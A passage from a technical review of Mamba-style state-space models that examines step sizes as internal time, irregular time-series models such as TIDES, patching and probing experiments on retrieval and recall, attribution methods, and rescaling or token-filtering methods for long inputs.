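They then ask which functions such a layer can approximate. With a diagonal A, the weight of an earlier input can depend on what happened since then only through ω_t - ω_s, the internal time between the two moments. In the five-token example, the steps at tokens 2 to 5 are 0.1, 2, 0.1 and 0.1. In any other order they would still add up to 2.3, and the layer would keep the same fraction of token 1. (In a trained model, reordering the tokens could change the steps themselves, because of the short convolution and the earlier layers.)

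The proof simplifies Mamba by letting the steps shrink toward zero, leaving out the dependence of C_t on the token, and replacing softplus with a function that can be exactly zero, so elapsed time could stay the same from one token to the next. The formula for the decay holds without these simplifications because it follows from unrolling the recurrence.

The loss of order matters for tasks such as tracking a sequence of shuffles. On a benchmark where the model has to combine permutations of five objects, Muca Cirone and colleagues found that a controlled equation with dense matrices needed one block to exceed 90 percent accuracy at every length from 3 to 20. S4, Mamba and a Transformer needed more blocks as the sequences grew, and at length 20 none of them succeeded with four. (Other researchers have managed it with architectures tailored to the task.)

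Stacking helps because the second layer computes its step sizes from the first layer's output, so they can depend on the order of earlier tokens. Muca Cirone and colleagues prove that a long enough stack of diagonal layers recovers the full range of functions. However, stacking makes interpretation harder because internal time differs between layers as well as between channels.

Not every path that drives a state is a clock. Walker, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Linear CDEs*, use several driving paths, each with its own matrix. The transition for one step is

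exp((change in ω¹) A¹ + (change in ω²) A² + …).

If these matrices do not commute, the result depends on the order of the steps, so the total elapsed time is not enough to determine it. Their models solve the permutation benchmark with a single layer, even when the matrices are block-diagonal with small blocks. A driving path can also decrease, whereas Mamba's softplus keeps every step positive, so elapsed time always increases. Positive steps also keep the state stable when A is negative.

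### When the steps add up to a time

The sum S_t determines the decay only if A is the same at every token, as in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. Mamba-3 by default computes A_t from the token, so the exponent becomes the sum of the products Δ_k A_k. One can still compute the total decay by adding up the log-decays, but not from the sum of the step sizes alone.

As Lahoti and colleagues report, a constant A performs about as well in Mamba-3, so designers could restore the fixed A at little cost. That would not restore everything, because Mamba-3 and Mamba-2 have only one decay rate per head. Consider two Mamba-2 heads:

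| Head | A | Δ at a filler word | Δ at a full stop | State kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | -1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.905, then 0.135 |
| Second | -10 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.905, then 0.135 |

Both heads forget identically, although we could describe the second as having a slower clock and a faster decay. The ratio between tokens is still meaningful, because in each head the full stop takes 20 times as long as the filler word, whatever the unit of time.

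Mamba-1 separates step size from decay rate better, because the 16 components of a channel share the same step size at each token but each has its own fixed decay rate. This is the best case for interpreting the step size as elapsed time, although the unit of time remains arbitrary.

### Internal time and physical time

Even in Mamba-1, internal time is not constrained to match real time. This hardly matters for ordinary text, because words have no timestamps, but it matters for hospital measurements or satellite images, where the gaps between observations are part of the data and a model has to use them.

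S5 multiplies its step size by the measured gap. Mamba's step size is already the output of a learned function, so users normally supply the gap as an additional input feature. The layer then computes

Δ_t = softplus(W [x_t, gap] + b)

and has to learn from data how the step should depend on the gap. Soydan and colleagues argue that this relationship need not stay proportional outside the range of gaps seen in training.

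To illustrate the problem, suppose the correct step equals the gap, and a softplus of a linear function of the gap matches it exactly at gaps of 0.5 and 1.5. The linear function is then 1.68 × gap - 1.27.

| Gap | Learned step | Implied decay rate (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.286 | 2.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.917 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 2.205 | 1.10 |

Within the fitted range, the error is at most about 9 percent. At a gap of 0.1, the step is almost three times as long as it should be, and a gap of zero gives a step of 0.25.

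TIDES, a model by Soydan and colleagues, addresses this problem by moving the input dependence from Δ to the decay rate. Δ is the measured time between observations, and the layer computes the real part of A, along with B and C, from each observation. The oscillation frequencies stay fixed. The projections that compute these input-dependent values start at zero, so training begins from a model equivalent to S5.

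Both A and Δ now vary from step to step, as in Mamba-3, but Δ is still a real time interval because it comes from the data, so the steps sum to the real elapsed time. That elapsed time no longer determines how much the state has decayed, since decay also depends on the values of A along the way. In Mamba-1, by contrast, internal time determines the decay but need not correspond to any physical duration.

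### The Fading Flash task

Soydan and colleagues designed a simulation to test separately whether a model can adapt its decay to the input and whether it can handle new time gaps. Flashes hit a few detectors in a row of 40, and the glow fades as the model moves along the row. The row has two or three zones with fade rates of 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0. The model receives the flashes, the zone at each position and the time gap, which is constant within a sequence, and must predict the glow. At a fade rate of 2, the glow keeps 82 percent of its brightness over a gap of 0.1 and 14 percent over a gap of 1.

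The main comparison is between S5, TIDES and a surrogate for Mamba. The surrogate is a bare SSM whose Δ, B and C depend on the input. It uses the zero-order hold and lacks Mamba's convolution and output gate. The gaps ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and from 0.1 to 2.0 in the tests.

S5's decay rates stayed constant, but it fitted the task poorly. The surrogate's rates drifted, and its error was low within the training range but rose sharply outside it. TIDES recovered the three correct rates, which stayed constant.

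In an appendix, Soydan and colleagues repeat the test with the official code for Mamba-2 and Mamba-3. At a gap of 0.1, the relative error was 6.56 percent for TIDES, 141.20 percent for Mamba-3 and 154.08 percent for Mamba-2. Both Mamba models did worse than always predicting the average brightness, which would give an error of 100 percent, so the failure is not limited to the surrogate. But each model was trained only once, and the task favors TIDES because the simulation computes the glow with the same kind of formula that TIDES uses for its state.

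The result also depends on how the Mamba models receive the gap. For small steps, softplus is close to an exponential, so a layer that receives the logarithm of the gap could produce a step almost exactly proportional to the gap. With softplus(ln(gap) - 4.6) and A = -100, the implied decay rate would stay within 1 percent of the correct value of 1 over the test range. Adding the logarithm of the zone's fade rate would also account for the zones. Soydan and colleagues supply the gap itself as an input channel, so their results do not show that a learned step must fail.

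A second alternative would be to multiply Mamba's learned step by the measured gap, making the decay exp(A × learned factor × gap). The recurrence would be the same whether the learned factor was treated as part of the step or part of the decay rate. Multiplying the exponent by the gap protects the model against unfamiliar gaps. TIDES goes further only in letting each component's rate vary separately.

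### Thinned recordings and evenly spaced data

A test on real recordings supports this explanation. Soydan and colleagues trained small single-layer models to classify worm movements from recordings with a random half of the time steps deleted, then varied the deleted share at test time. Deleting 90 percent makes the average gap between the remaining steps five times as long as in training. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

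| Model | Step size | 10% deleted | 50% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | Measured gap | 41.9 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| TIDES with fixed decay rates | Measured gap | 69.5 | 69.5 | 68.6 |
| TIDES | Measured gap | 75.2 | 74.3 | 71.4 |
| Mamba surrogate | Learned | 70.5 | 70.5 | 40.0 |
| Mamba | Learned | 75.2 | 77.1 | 41.9 |
| Mamba-2 | Learned | 74.3 | 76.2 | 45.7 |
| Mamba-3 | Learned | 73.3 | 75.2 | 56.2 |

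The surrogate is most usefully compared with TIDES with fixed decay rates, because both compute B and C from the input, keep A fixed, and differ mainly in the step size. They perform about equally well until 90 percent of the data is missing, when the surrogate falls to 40.0 percent and TIDES with fixed decay rates stays at 68.6 percent. Selective decay rates add a few points at every level of missing data but are not the source of the robustness.

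At 50 percent, the level used in training, all three official Mamba models score slightly higher than TIDES. A learned step size therefore seems adequate when the test gaps resemble the training gaps. S5's low score is weak evidence about S5 in general, since a tuned version reaches 81.1 percent on the complete recordings.

TIDES also averaged 66.1 percent accuracy on six standard classification datasets from the UEA archive, compared with 64.7 for Mamba-3 and 61.8 for S5. The observations in these datasets are evenly spaced, so the time between them is constant and the result is not evidence about elapsed time. On such data, TIDES amounts to a model with a separate gate for each state component. Its lead over Mamba-3 is also small compared with the variation between data splits, typically 2 to 6 points on a single dataset.

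Soydan and colleagues compare TIDES with one reference model on each of eight naturally irregular datasets, such as telescope observations and satellite images of crops. TIDES matches or exceeds the reference model on six. None of these comparisons includes a Mamba model, so the evidence that a learned step fails on unfamiliar gaps comes from the simulation and the artificially thinned recordings.

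## What patching and probing step sizes shows in trained models

Researchers can record the step sizes that a trained Mamba computes, compare them between tokens, or patch them by substituting values from another run. Patching is the stronger test, because step sizes can differ between two kinds of token without the difference affecting the output.

### Finding one number in a phonebook

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) patched step sizes in a retrieval task. The prompt begins with a request to memorize a named person's phone number, continues with a phonebook that has a name and a random ten-digit number on each line, and ends by repeating the request. A model that uses the early request can ignore every other line and store only ten digits, about 33 bits of information. The state has more than a million numbers per layer, so its size should not be the limiting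 factor. Yet Waleffe and colleagues had found in 2024 that Mamba does much worse than Transformers when the request comes first.

In a second version of the task, the word "target" appears directly before the correct entry. This adds at most two tokens and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

Yarden and colleagues tested two Mamba-2 models. NVIDIA's is a general language model with 8 billion parameters and 56 layers. Mistral's Codestral Mamba specializes in code and has 7.3 billion parameters and 64 layers. Each phonebook length had 500 prompts, and an answer counted as correct only if all ten digits matched. Accuracy fell as the phonebook grew, but it fell much less with the flag, which more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

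They replaced each number with one of 20 professions to test whether the models failed to store the number or failed to read it out. They then trained probes, which are linear classifiers, to predict the target's profession from a layer's state after the target entry. With the flag, the probes were more accurate and succeeded from earlier layers on. The difference therefore arises at least partly before readout, when the model updates its state.

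For the patching experiment, they ran both versions of each prompt and recorded Δ_t at the ten digits of the target number. They then inserted the values from one run into the other, in all layers and all 128 heads. In another experiment, they multiplied the unflagged run's own values by a constant. The phonebooks had 150 entries for the NVIDIA model and 400 for Codestral.

| Prompt | Δ_t at the ten target digits | Accuracy |
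|---|---|---|
| No flag | From the flagged run | Rises almost to the flagged level |
| Flag | From the unflagged run | Falls to the unflagged level |
| No flag | Own values, scaled up | Nearly perfect |
| No flag | Own values, scaled down | Can fall almost to zero |

The patching result is strong causal evidence because it works in both directions. Nearly all of the flag's benefit depends on the step sizes at ten tokens, although the flag could also have acted through B_t, C_t or the step sizes at the following entries.

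The scaling result shows that the state can hold the number if the right tokens get large steps. But the researchers chose those tokens, so the result does not show that the model could find them itself. Scaling up the steps for the ten digits of a different entry would test whether step sizes control which number the model stores. If they do, the model should often return the wrong person's number.

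### Decay or writing

Neither intervention shows which effect of Δ_t matters, because Yarden and colleagues always change decay and writing together.

A phonebook of 150 entries has more than 2,000 tokens, so the model has to retain a number from the middle over about 1,000 more tokens. For a head to keep at least 37 percent of that number, its log-decay per step can average at most 0.001 in magnitude over those tokens. More than half of them are digits, so the average at the digits of other entries can be at most 0.002.

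If the target digits' steps start at similar values and are multiplied by five, this head erases up to 10 percent of its older content over the ten digits instead of 2 percent, while each digit enters with five times its previous weight. So in the heads that can carry the number to the end, scaling the steps changes how strongly the head writes new digits much more than how much older content it erases.

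Scaling the step down supports the same conclusion. At a tenth of the original step, the head erases almost nothing and the digits enter with a tenth of their weight. Missing digits would easily explain a collapse in accuracy, but it is hard to see how keeping slightly more of the older state would cause one. This explanation is inferred from the update formula, not measured. It also leaves out heads that forget quickly, which might help assemble the number before slower heads store it.

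Patching decay and writing separately would settle the question. Take a head with A = -0.02, where Δ_t at a target digit is 0.05 without the flag and 0.2 with it:

| Patched from the flagged run | State kept | Input weight (times B_t) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| Δ_t | 0.996 | 0.2 |
| Decay only | 0.996 | 0.05 |
| Writing only | 0.999 | 0.2 |

This requires no new kernel. To patch only the writing, one can leave Δ_t alone and multiply the head's input x_t by 0.2/0.05 = 4 in the state update. To patch only the decay, one inserts the flagged Δ_t and divides the input by 4. (The skip connection, which carries x_t directly to the output, has to keep the original value.)

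For this head, no single Δ_t produces either of the last two rows. Each row changes only one of the two numbers in the discrete recurrence, but in continuous terms it would require a change in B_t as well. If patching the writing alone restored accuracy, the flag would be better described as amplifying the digits than as making them last longer. If accuracy returned only when both numbers changed together, the case for treating Δ_t as a single quantity would be stronger.

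### When the step sizes reflect relevance

Yarden and colleagues also asked why the step sizes are wrong without the flag. Each layer computes Δ_t from the current token's representation, the vector built up by the previous layers. The layer can respond to the fact that a digit belongs to the requested person only if that vector already contains this information.

They trained probes to distinguish the last digit of the target number from those of the other numbers. With the flag, the representation separates the two after one or two layers. Without it, the separation improves over almost ten layers before leveling off. Probes given only the 128 step sizes lag several layers behind those given the representation in both versions. Their accuracy starts to rise near the layer where the representation first separates the digits, and keeps rising for about ten layers.

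Accuracy rose gradually as Δ_t was patched in layer 1 alone, then in layers 1 and 2, and so on through the whole network. Most of the rise came in the early and middle layers. In the earlier of these layers, the step sizes did not yet separate the target well from the other entries.

Yarden and colleagues conclude that selection often operates on a relevance signal "that has not yet arrived". But they also report from their probes that the representation separates the target perfectly throughout the critical range. This suggests a narrower explanation, that the information is present in these layers but the linear projection that computes Δ_t makes little use of it. The cause could then be training rather than architecture, a possibility they also raise. Retraining only the Δ projections of the critical layers on this task would test this.

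Part of the lag may also come from the probes. A representation has 4,096 numbers and a layer has only 128 step sizes, so a linear probe on the representation has many more directions in which to find a weak signal. This does not affect the patching results, which involve no probe.

They also patched the whole representation at the ten digits, which changes B_t and C_t along with Δ_t. The pattern of gains closely resembled that for Δ_t alone, and they infer that wrong step sizes are the dominant cause of failure. The comparison shows that correcting B_t and C_t adds little once Δ_t is right, but not that correcting B_t alone would fail. A larger B_t could also write the digits more strongly, so patching B_t might restore accuracy too if the strength of writing is what matters.

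### Erasing without writing

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) studies how recall depends on position and includes an intervention that changes only the decay. Falcon Mamba 7B and the original Mamba with 1.4 billion parameters were given lists of 8 to 128 statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", and then asked for the object of one of them. The study used 50 lists for each position tested. Recall was best for the first statements (primacy) and the last ones (recency), and worst in the middle.

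They suspected that a few channels with very slow decay preserve the first statements. To find these channels, they multiplied the values of Ā_t from the second token to the end of the list. They counted a channel as long-term memory if more than 70 percent of its state components kept at least 70 percent of their content. In terms of the running total S from the previous section, this product is exp(A (S_T - S_1)), where T is the last token, so the criterion limits how much internal time can pass. If a channel has 16 components and A still has its initial values of -1 to -16, at least 12 components must qualify, so the whole list can take no more than 0.03 units of internal time. Over 100 tokens, that is an average step of 0.0003, below the usual starting range.

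Airlangga and colleagues then took the three layers with the most long-term channels and set Ā_t to zero in those channels at the first statement. Recall of that statement dropped sharply, while zeroing Ā_t in an equal number of random channels had little effect.

They describe this as blocking early information from entering the channels. But the intervention leaves the input term intact, so it removes only what the state held before, and the current token still enters. No step size could do this, since a step large enough to clear the state would also write the current token very strongly. The intervention is therefore simple to describe in terms of Ā_t but can't be described in terms of Δ_t alone.

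The result supports the claim that a few slow channels carry the first statement. However, the random channels are a weak control, since most of them would have lost that statement before the query anyway. The procedure also selects channels using a single input, but in a selective model a channel that is slow on one text may be fast on another. The experiment also does not settle the question about the phonebook, because erasing the state is a much larger intervention than the small changes in decay that a flag would cause there.

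Airlangga and colleagues report only observations of Δ_t itself. They repeated a token every 2 to 64 positions in sequences of 64 tokens and recorded the step sizes. The average Δ_t over all layers and channels was larger when repetitions were further apart. They suggest that this could explain why recall in the middle of the list is worse when every statement uses the same verb.

This explanation is weak. Frequent repetition lowers the average Δ_t, which should slow forgetting rather than speed it up. The account of individual layers also conflicts with the overall trend, since according to one caption, longer gaps between repetitions go with smaller steps in early layers. An average over channels is also a poor measure of memory. If 99 channels have a step of 0.1 and one has a step of 0.0003, the average is about 0.1, but that one channel may hold everything the model remembers from the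 start of the list.

### Activations labeled delta-sensitive

Another line of work uses Δ in its terminology but does not change Δ itself. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for places where information must pass through a narrow part of the network. In the smallest Mamba (130 million parameters), they found one in layer 20 of 24. They multiplied selected activations in that layer by 5 or 2 and report that performance improved by 8.27 percent on average across seven models and six benchmarks.

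They call the selected activations "delta-sensitive subspaces" because they take strong variation to reflect updates controlled by Δ. But they select activations only by their variance over a large text corpus, and an activation can also vary because B_t, C_t or the input varies. The label is also broad, covering 668 of 768 candidates. Of these, 435 lowered next-token accuracy by at least 2 percent when removed, and those received the factor of 5.

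The reported results are hard to reconcile. The largest gain reported for Mamba is 17.5 percent, on IFEval, a test of instruction following, yet the average gain reported for the same model is 23.32 percent. In a comparison of steering targets, steering the delta-sensitive activations in layer 20 only matches the unsteered model's IFEval score of 72.5 percent. Steering "high-variance subspaces" lowers the score to 33.5 percent, even though the delta-sensitive activations are also defined by high variance.

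The closest link to the step size comes from a separate analysis that splits the weights into sparsely used parts. Mohan and colleagues attribute much of the bottleneck to the learned bias in the formula for Δ_t. One could test this directly by shifting that bias in layer 20 so that small steps roughly double or halve, then measuring recall at different distances. Multiplying activations by 5 does not test this claim, because it leaves that layer's decay factors unchanged.

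They also retrained a modified architecture, Stable-Mamba, which performs better on long inputs. It updates states in parallel at several timescales, but it also includes sparse attention, additional gates and other changes. They did not test these changes separately, so we can't estimate how much the timescales contribute to the improvement.

### A market signal that disappeared under controls

Probing can also find structure that the model never learned. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*. They trained a six-layer Mamba on about 21 years of daily data for fifty large US stocks to predict returns over the next five days, then tested whether its internal values distinguish rising, falling and sideways markets.

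They decomposed the hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In an earlier version of the study, a classifier recovered the market regime from these features with an F1 score of 1.00, which is perfect. (F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how many of its positive answers are right.)

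That score had two causes. Some of the Mamba's inputs overlapped with the market returns, volatility and interest rates that a statistical model had used to assign the regime labels. The Mamba had also been trained on a second task, predicting these labels. For the controlled version, Roy and colleagues removed the three overlapping inputs and the second task, and chose the stocks without hindsight. They also tested an independent label built from data that the Mamba did not receive.

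| Basis of the prediction | F1, original label | F1, independent label |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the trained Mamba | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| Features of an untrained Mamba | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| Raw inputs | 0.435 | 0.341 |
| Random guessing | 0.077 | 0.315 |

The trained model's features predicted the original label less well than its raw inputs did, and only slightly better than features from a network with random weights. F1 was between about 0.37 and 0.40 when only one of the two problems was present, so the perfect score required both.

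The step sizes had shown an equally attractive pattern. The earlier version described one layer as a crisis detector, others as noise filters, and nearly all 512 channels as carrying information about the regime. Under the controls, these are the average step sizes:

| Layer | Falling market | Sideways | Rising market | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.725 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.136 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.720 | 0.717 | 0.150 |
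| 2 | 0.722 | 0.718 | 0.717 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.723 | 0.720 | 0.719 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 0.726 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.732 | 0.727 | 0.725 | 0.169 |

The last column, η², is the share of the variation in a layer's average step size that the regime accounts for, using the independent label. Roy and colleagues call the effect statistically detectable but economically negligible. "Negligible" is a fair description of the difference in step sizes, which is about one percent between falling and rising markets. In layer 1, a component with A = -1 would keep 48.4 percent of its state per day in a falling market and 48.8 percent in a rising one. The word does not fit the η² values in this column well, because common rules of thumb count 0.06 as a medium effect and 0.14 as a large one. For individual channels, η² averages only about 0.03.

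The averages are also only 3 to 6 percent above a default value. As printed, the formula for Δ_t in this model has no bias, so an input that contributes nothing gives softplus(0) = 0.693. Training may therefore have changed the typical step size very little. At these step sizes, a component with A = -1 forgets about half of its state every day.

The model also cannot predict returns. Its R² is about -0.008, slightly worse than always predicting the average. We would not expect a network that learned nothing useful about markets to adjust its step sizes to them, so the null result is weak evidence about Mamba models that perform their task well.

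Roy and colleagues also tested whether spikes in Δ_t signal a change of regime. At the best threshold, 2.4 percent of the alarms were correct, compared with 2.1 percent by chance (p = 0.21). A few autoencoder features followed an official index of financial stress that was not among the inputs, with correlations up to 0.79. These features may simply track market volatility.

The phonebook experiments are less vulnerable to these problems, because the target and its digits are random and patching tests causal effects directly. An untrained model would still be a useful control for the probes on flagged prompts. The word "target" comes only about a dozen tokens before the last digit, so a probe might detect it even in a network with random weights.

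### Dividing an output between Δ_t and the input

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Some researchers use Δ_t to measure a token's importance, for example to decide which tokens to drop from a long text. This is risky because, in the phonebook results without a flag, the early layers do not give the important digits clearly different step sizes.

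More elaborate methods trace the output back through the network, and they need a rule for handling Δ_t, which multiplies the input but also depends on it. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) describes MambaLRP as treating Δ_t, B_t and C_t as constants. This makes the state update linear in x_t, and the method passes all credit along that linear path. In the phonebook task, such a method would miss the main effect of the word "target", which is to change the step sizes at later tokens.

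Kakati and Puhan's method, MambaLIFT, compares the output for an image with the output for a reference image, such as random noise, and divides the difference among the factors that changed, including Δ_t. When two factors change together, each gets half of their joint effect. When all three factors of Δ_t B_t x_t change, each gets a third of the part that depends on all three.

Suppose a component has A = -1 and an old state of 2, and B_t is 1 for both images. The reference has a step size of 0.1 and an input x_t of 1, while the image has a step size of 0.3 and an input of 2.

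| Source of the change | Share |
|---|---|
| Δ_t through writing | +0.300 |
| Δ_t through decay | -0.328 |
| x_t | +0.200 |
| Total change in the new state | +0.172 |

The step Δ_t tripled the weight of the input and erased much more of the old state, but these two effects almost cancel, so its combined share is only -0.028. A researcher who saw only that number might conclude that Δ_t hardly matters here. The discrete description is clearly more informative in this example because it separates decay from writing.

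Kakati and Puhan applied the method to VMamba, an image classifier that scans each picture in four directions. When they kept only the writing route of Δ_t, the map of important pixels had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the full map, compared with 0.763 when they kept only the decay route. Writing therefore shapes these maps more than decay does. This agrees with the inference about the phonebook task, although the model and the kind of evidence are very different.

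Giving Δ_t a share of the attribution improves the ranking of pixels only slightly. Each ranking was tested by replacing pixels with the average color, in order of importance and in the reverse order, and measuring how differently the output changed. MambaLIFT, which gives Δ_t a share, scored 4.16 on the smaller of two models and 3.81 on the larger. MambaLRP, which holds Δ_t constant, scored 3.88 and 3.72. The methods were nearly equal when pixels were replaced with a blurred version instead. They also differ in other ways, so even the small gain may not be due to Δ_t.

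The shares are much less useful for predicting interventions. Kakati and Puhan replaced Δ_t in one block at a time with its value for the reference image and measured how much the output fell. The rank correlation between this drop and the share of Δ_t was 0.25 with noise as the reference, 0.19 with a uniform average color and 0.02 with a blurred image. For Δ_t, B_t and C_t together, the correlations were slightly negative. The shares always add up to the full difference in the output, but they do not estimate the effect of changing one factor alone. When Kakati and Puhan tested a version of the method with tiny changes to the image, shares and measured effects agreed to within 0.14 percent. They disagree for larger changes because the effect of one factor then depends on the values of the others.

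## Rescaling step sizes or decay rates for longer inputs

The original Mamba language models were trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens and perform badly on much longer texts. Azizi, Kundu and colleagues (2025) report in *MambaExtend* that the perplexity of Mamba-1.4B on the Pile, a large text collection, rises from 4.34 at 2,000 tokens to 260 at 32,000 and 6,304 at 64,000. They and three other groups recovered much of the lost performance by rescaling Δ or A, or by skipping tokens whose step sizes are small. Because these methods intervene on trained models, they also test what Δ and A do.

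### What survives at eight times the training length

As shown earlier, a component with a constant A keeps a fraction exp(A × sum of later step sizes) of an early token. The exponent, called the accumulated log-decay, grows in magnitude with every token. Suppose a channel's step size averages 0.001 regardless of text length. The table shows how much of the first token three of its components keep, and how close their states come to their resting level under a constant input.

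| A | First token kept, 2,000 tokens | First token kept, 16,000 tokens | Share of resting level, 2,000 tokens | Share of resting level, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -10 | 0.000000002 | practically 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| -1 | 0.135 | 0.0000001 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| -0.1 | 0.819 | 0.202 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

The fast component behaves the same at both lengths because it retains only recent tokens. The middle component retains the first token to the end of a training sequence but loses it in the longer text. The slow component still retains it, but its state has 4.4 times the magnitude it had at the end of a training sequence.

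Forgetting explains why a model cannot retrieve a fact from the start of a long text, but it does not explain a perplexity of 6,304. If the step sizes stay the same, the last 2,000 tokens have the same weights at position 64,000 as in a short text, and a model that used only those tokens should still have a perplexity of about 4. Something must therefore also disturb the processing of recent tokens.

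Oversized states are a plausible cause of rising perplexity on long inputs. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, measured state norms in Mamba2-1.3B on PG-19, a collection of books. The largest norm stayed near 160 up to 4,000 tokens, then rose to 876 at 8,000 and 1,241 at 16,000. Perplexity on PG-19 rose from 10.5 at 4,000 tokens to 25.5 at 8,000. But the norm levels off after 16,000 tokens while perplexity climbs to 1,479 at 64,000, so the largest norm cannot fully explain the increase.

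Lu and colleagues also derive a formula for the limiting norm and conclude that the state explodes when eigenvalues are near 1 and vanishes when they are near 0. The second conclusion is doubtful, because a component with Ā near 0 holds the newest input, whose size does not depend on the length of the text, yet the printed formula gives a norm of zero.

Step sizes also change with input length. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, summed Δ_t over texts of different lengths in Mamba-130M. In most layers the sum grew in proportion to length, but it grew much faster in layers 16 and 17, which carry information furthest. The average step in those layers must therefore increase at later positions, so the real loss is larger than in the table above.

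### Dropping tokens with small steps

DeciMamba shortens the sequence inside the network. From a chosen layer on, it averages each token's Δ_t over all channels and keeps only a fixed number of tokens with the highest averages. Ben-Kish and colleagues reason that a token with a step near zero barely changes the state, so removing it should do little harm.

They trained Mamba-130M, with and without this mechanism, to find which of 11 documents (about 2,200 tokens) matches a query, then tested both versions with up to 160 documents (about 32,000 tokens). The table gives accuracy in percent.

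| Documents | 20 | 60 | 100 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 74.0 | 45.3 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| DeciMamba | 77.3 | 65.3 | 37.0 | 5.3 |

The gain was larger on passkey retrieval, where the model must find a five-digit code hidden in unrelated text. After fine-tuning on 2,000-token sequences, Mamba-130M found the code reliably up to 8,000 tokens and in 80 percent of cases at 16,000, while DeciMamba still found it at 128,000.

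Retrieval depends heavily on how many tokens reach each layer. In one variant, Ben-Kish and colleagues kept the top half of the tokens at each layer instead of a fixed number, and retrieval worked only up to 32,000 tokens. At that length, layer 17 received 1,002 tokens, compared with 65 in training. This fits the accumulated-decay explanation, because the layer again had to process many more steps than in training.

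Ben-Kish and colleagues evaluated Δ_t as a measure of token importance by comparing three rules for choosing which tokens to keep in Mamba-1.4B, without retraining the model. Keeping the tokens with the largest Δ_t gave the lowest perplexity, and keeping those with the largest vector norm did somewhat worse. At long lengths, even keeping random tokens worked better than processing the whole text, so much of the benefit comes from shortening the sequence.

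A calculation suggests that the choice of tokens matters too. Suppose one token in eight has a step of 0.004 and the others have a step of 0.0005:

| Tokens processed | Sum of steps | First token kept, A = -1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (training length) | 1.875 | 0.153 |
| All 16,000 | 15 | 0.0000003 |
| 2,000 with the largest steps | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 2,000 at random | 1.875 | 0.153 |

Random selection restores the accumulated decay completely, while selection by Δ_t leaves it more than four times too large because it keeps the tokens that erase the most. Selection by Δ_t still performs better, which suggests that decay is not the only factor and that tokens with large steps carry more useful information on average.

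The score works only in some layers. When Ben-Kish and colleagues started dropping tokens at layer 8 of 24, passkey retrieval failed completely; starting at layer 12 worked best. They observed that step sizes in the early layers are further from zero for all tokens, and suggest that the representations there are still too weak to rank tokens. This agrees with Yarden and colleagues' phonebook study, in which step sizes reflected a token's relevance only several layers after its representation did.

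### Filtering only the channels with long memory

Averaging over channels also hides differences in how far back they reach. In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that most channels of Mamba-130M respond only to nearby tokens, while others reach back over the full 2,000-token training length. On 16,000-token inputs, these "global" channels did not extend their reach.

LongMamba therefore filters tokens only in global channels, the ones that keep more than a fraction θ of their state over the training length. If Δ_t falls below a limit g in such a channel, the method sets Ā_t to 1 and the input weight to 0. This is equivalent to a step size of exactly zero, which Mamba's softplus function can approach but never reach. The token still enters the local channels and the later layers.

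Ye and colleagues choose g for each channel and text length so that the accumulated decay returns to its training value. In the example above, only about 470 of the 2,000 tokens with large steps could then pass the filter. Which tokens are filtered out as unimportant therefore depends on the length of the text. A token whose step is large enough to pass in a text of 4,000 tokens may fail in one of 16,000.

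They tested the method without retraining any weights. The table gives average scores on LongBench-E, which contains 13 tasks with long texts, such as question answering and code completion.

| Model | Unmodified | DeciMamba | LongMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 8.37 | 13.38 | 17.33 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 8.21 | not tested | 17.34 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 11.43 | not tested | 17.82 |

Ye and colleagues tuned θ on this same benchmark, which favors their method. The effect is probably small, since Mamba2-1.3B scored between 14.87 and 17.34 for every θ they tried from 0.00001 to 0.075. On PG-19, perplexity stayed below 20 up to 60,000 tokens for all three models.

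Zamba2, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers, was trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens. On RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval and reasoning tasks, LongMamba raised Zamba2's average score from 7.0 to 31.6 percent at 16,000 tokens and from 2.7 to 13.8 percent at 32,000. Attention layers evidently do not prevent this kind of failure in a hybrid. They may contribute to it, because Transformers can also fail beyond their training length. In Azizi and colleagues' comparison, the perplexity of TinyLLaMA, a small Transformer, rose from 4.6 at 2,000 tokens to 62.6 at 4,000.

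The label "global" is misleading for Mamba-1.4B, where the best θ was 10^(-30). At this threshold, a channel can count as global even if its slowest component has a time constant of only about 30 tokens. The filter therefore also changes channels that retain information for only a sentence or two, which cannot be the bottleneck for information from 30,000 tokens back. The label fits Mamba2-1.3B much better, because its θ of 0.05 corresponds to a time constant of about 670 tokens.

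### Multiplying the step sizes by a learned factor

MambaExtend keeps every token and multiplies the step size Δ_t by a factor s. If step sizes follow the same distribution at every length, then for an input eight times the training length, s = 1/8 returns the accumulated decay to its value in training.

Azizi and colleagues began with a single factor s for all layers of Mamba-1.4B. At 32,000 tokens, the best value lowered perplexity from about 268 to 23.5, still far above the level at 2,000 tokens. Perplexity may have stayed high partly because a single factor also lengthens the memory of components that were working well. With s = 1/16, a component that averaged over the last 10 tokens would average over the last 160.

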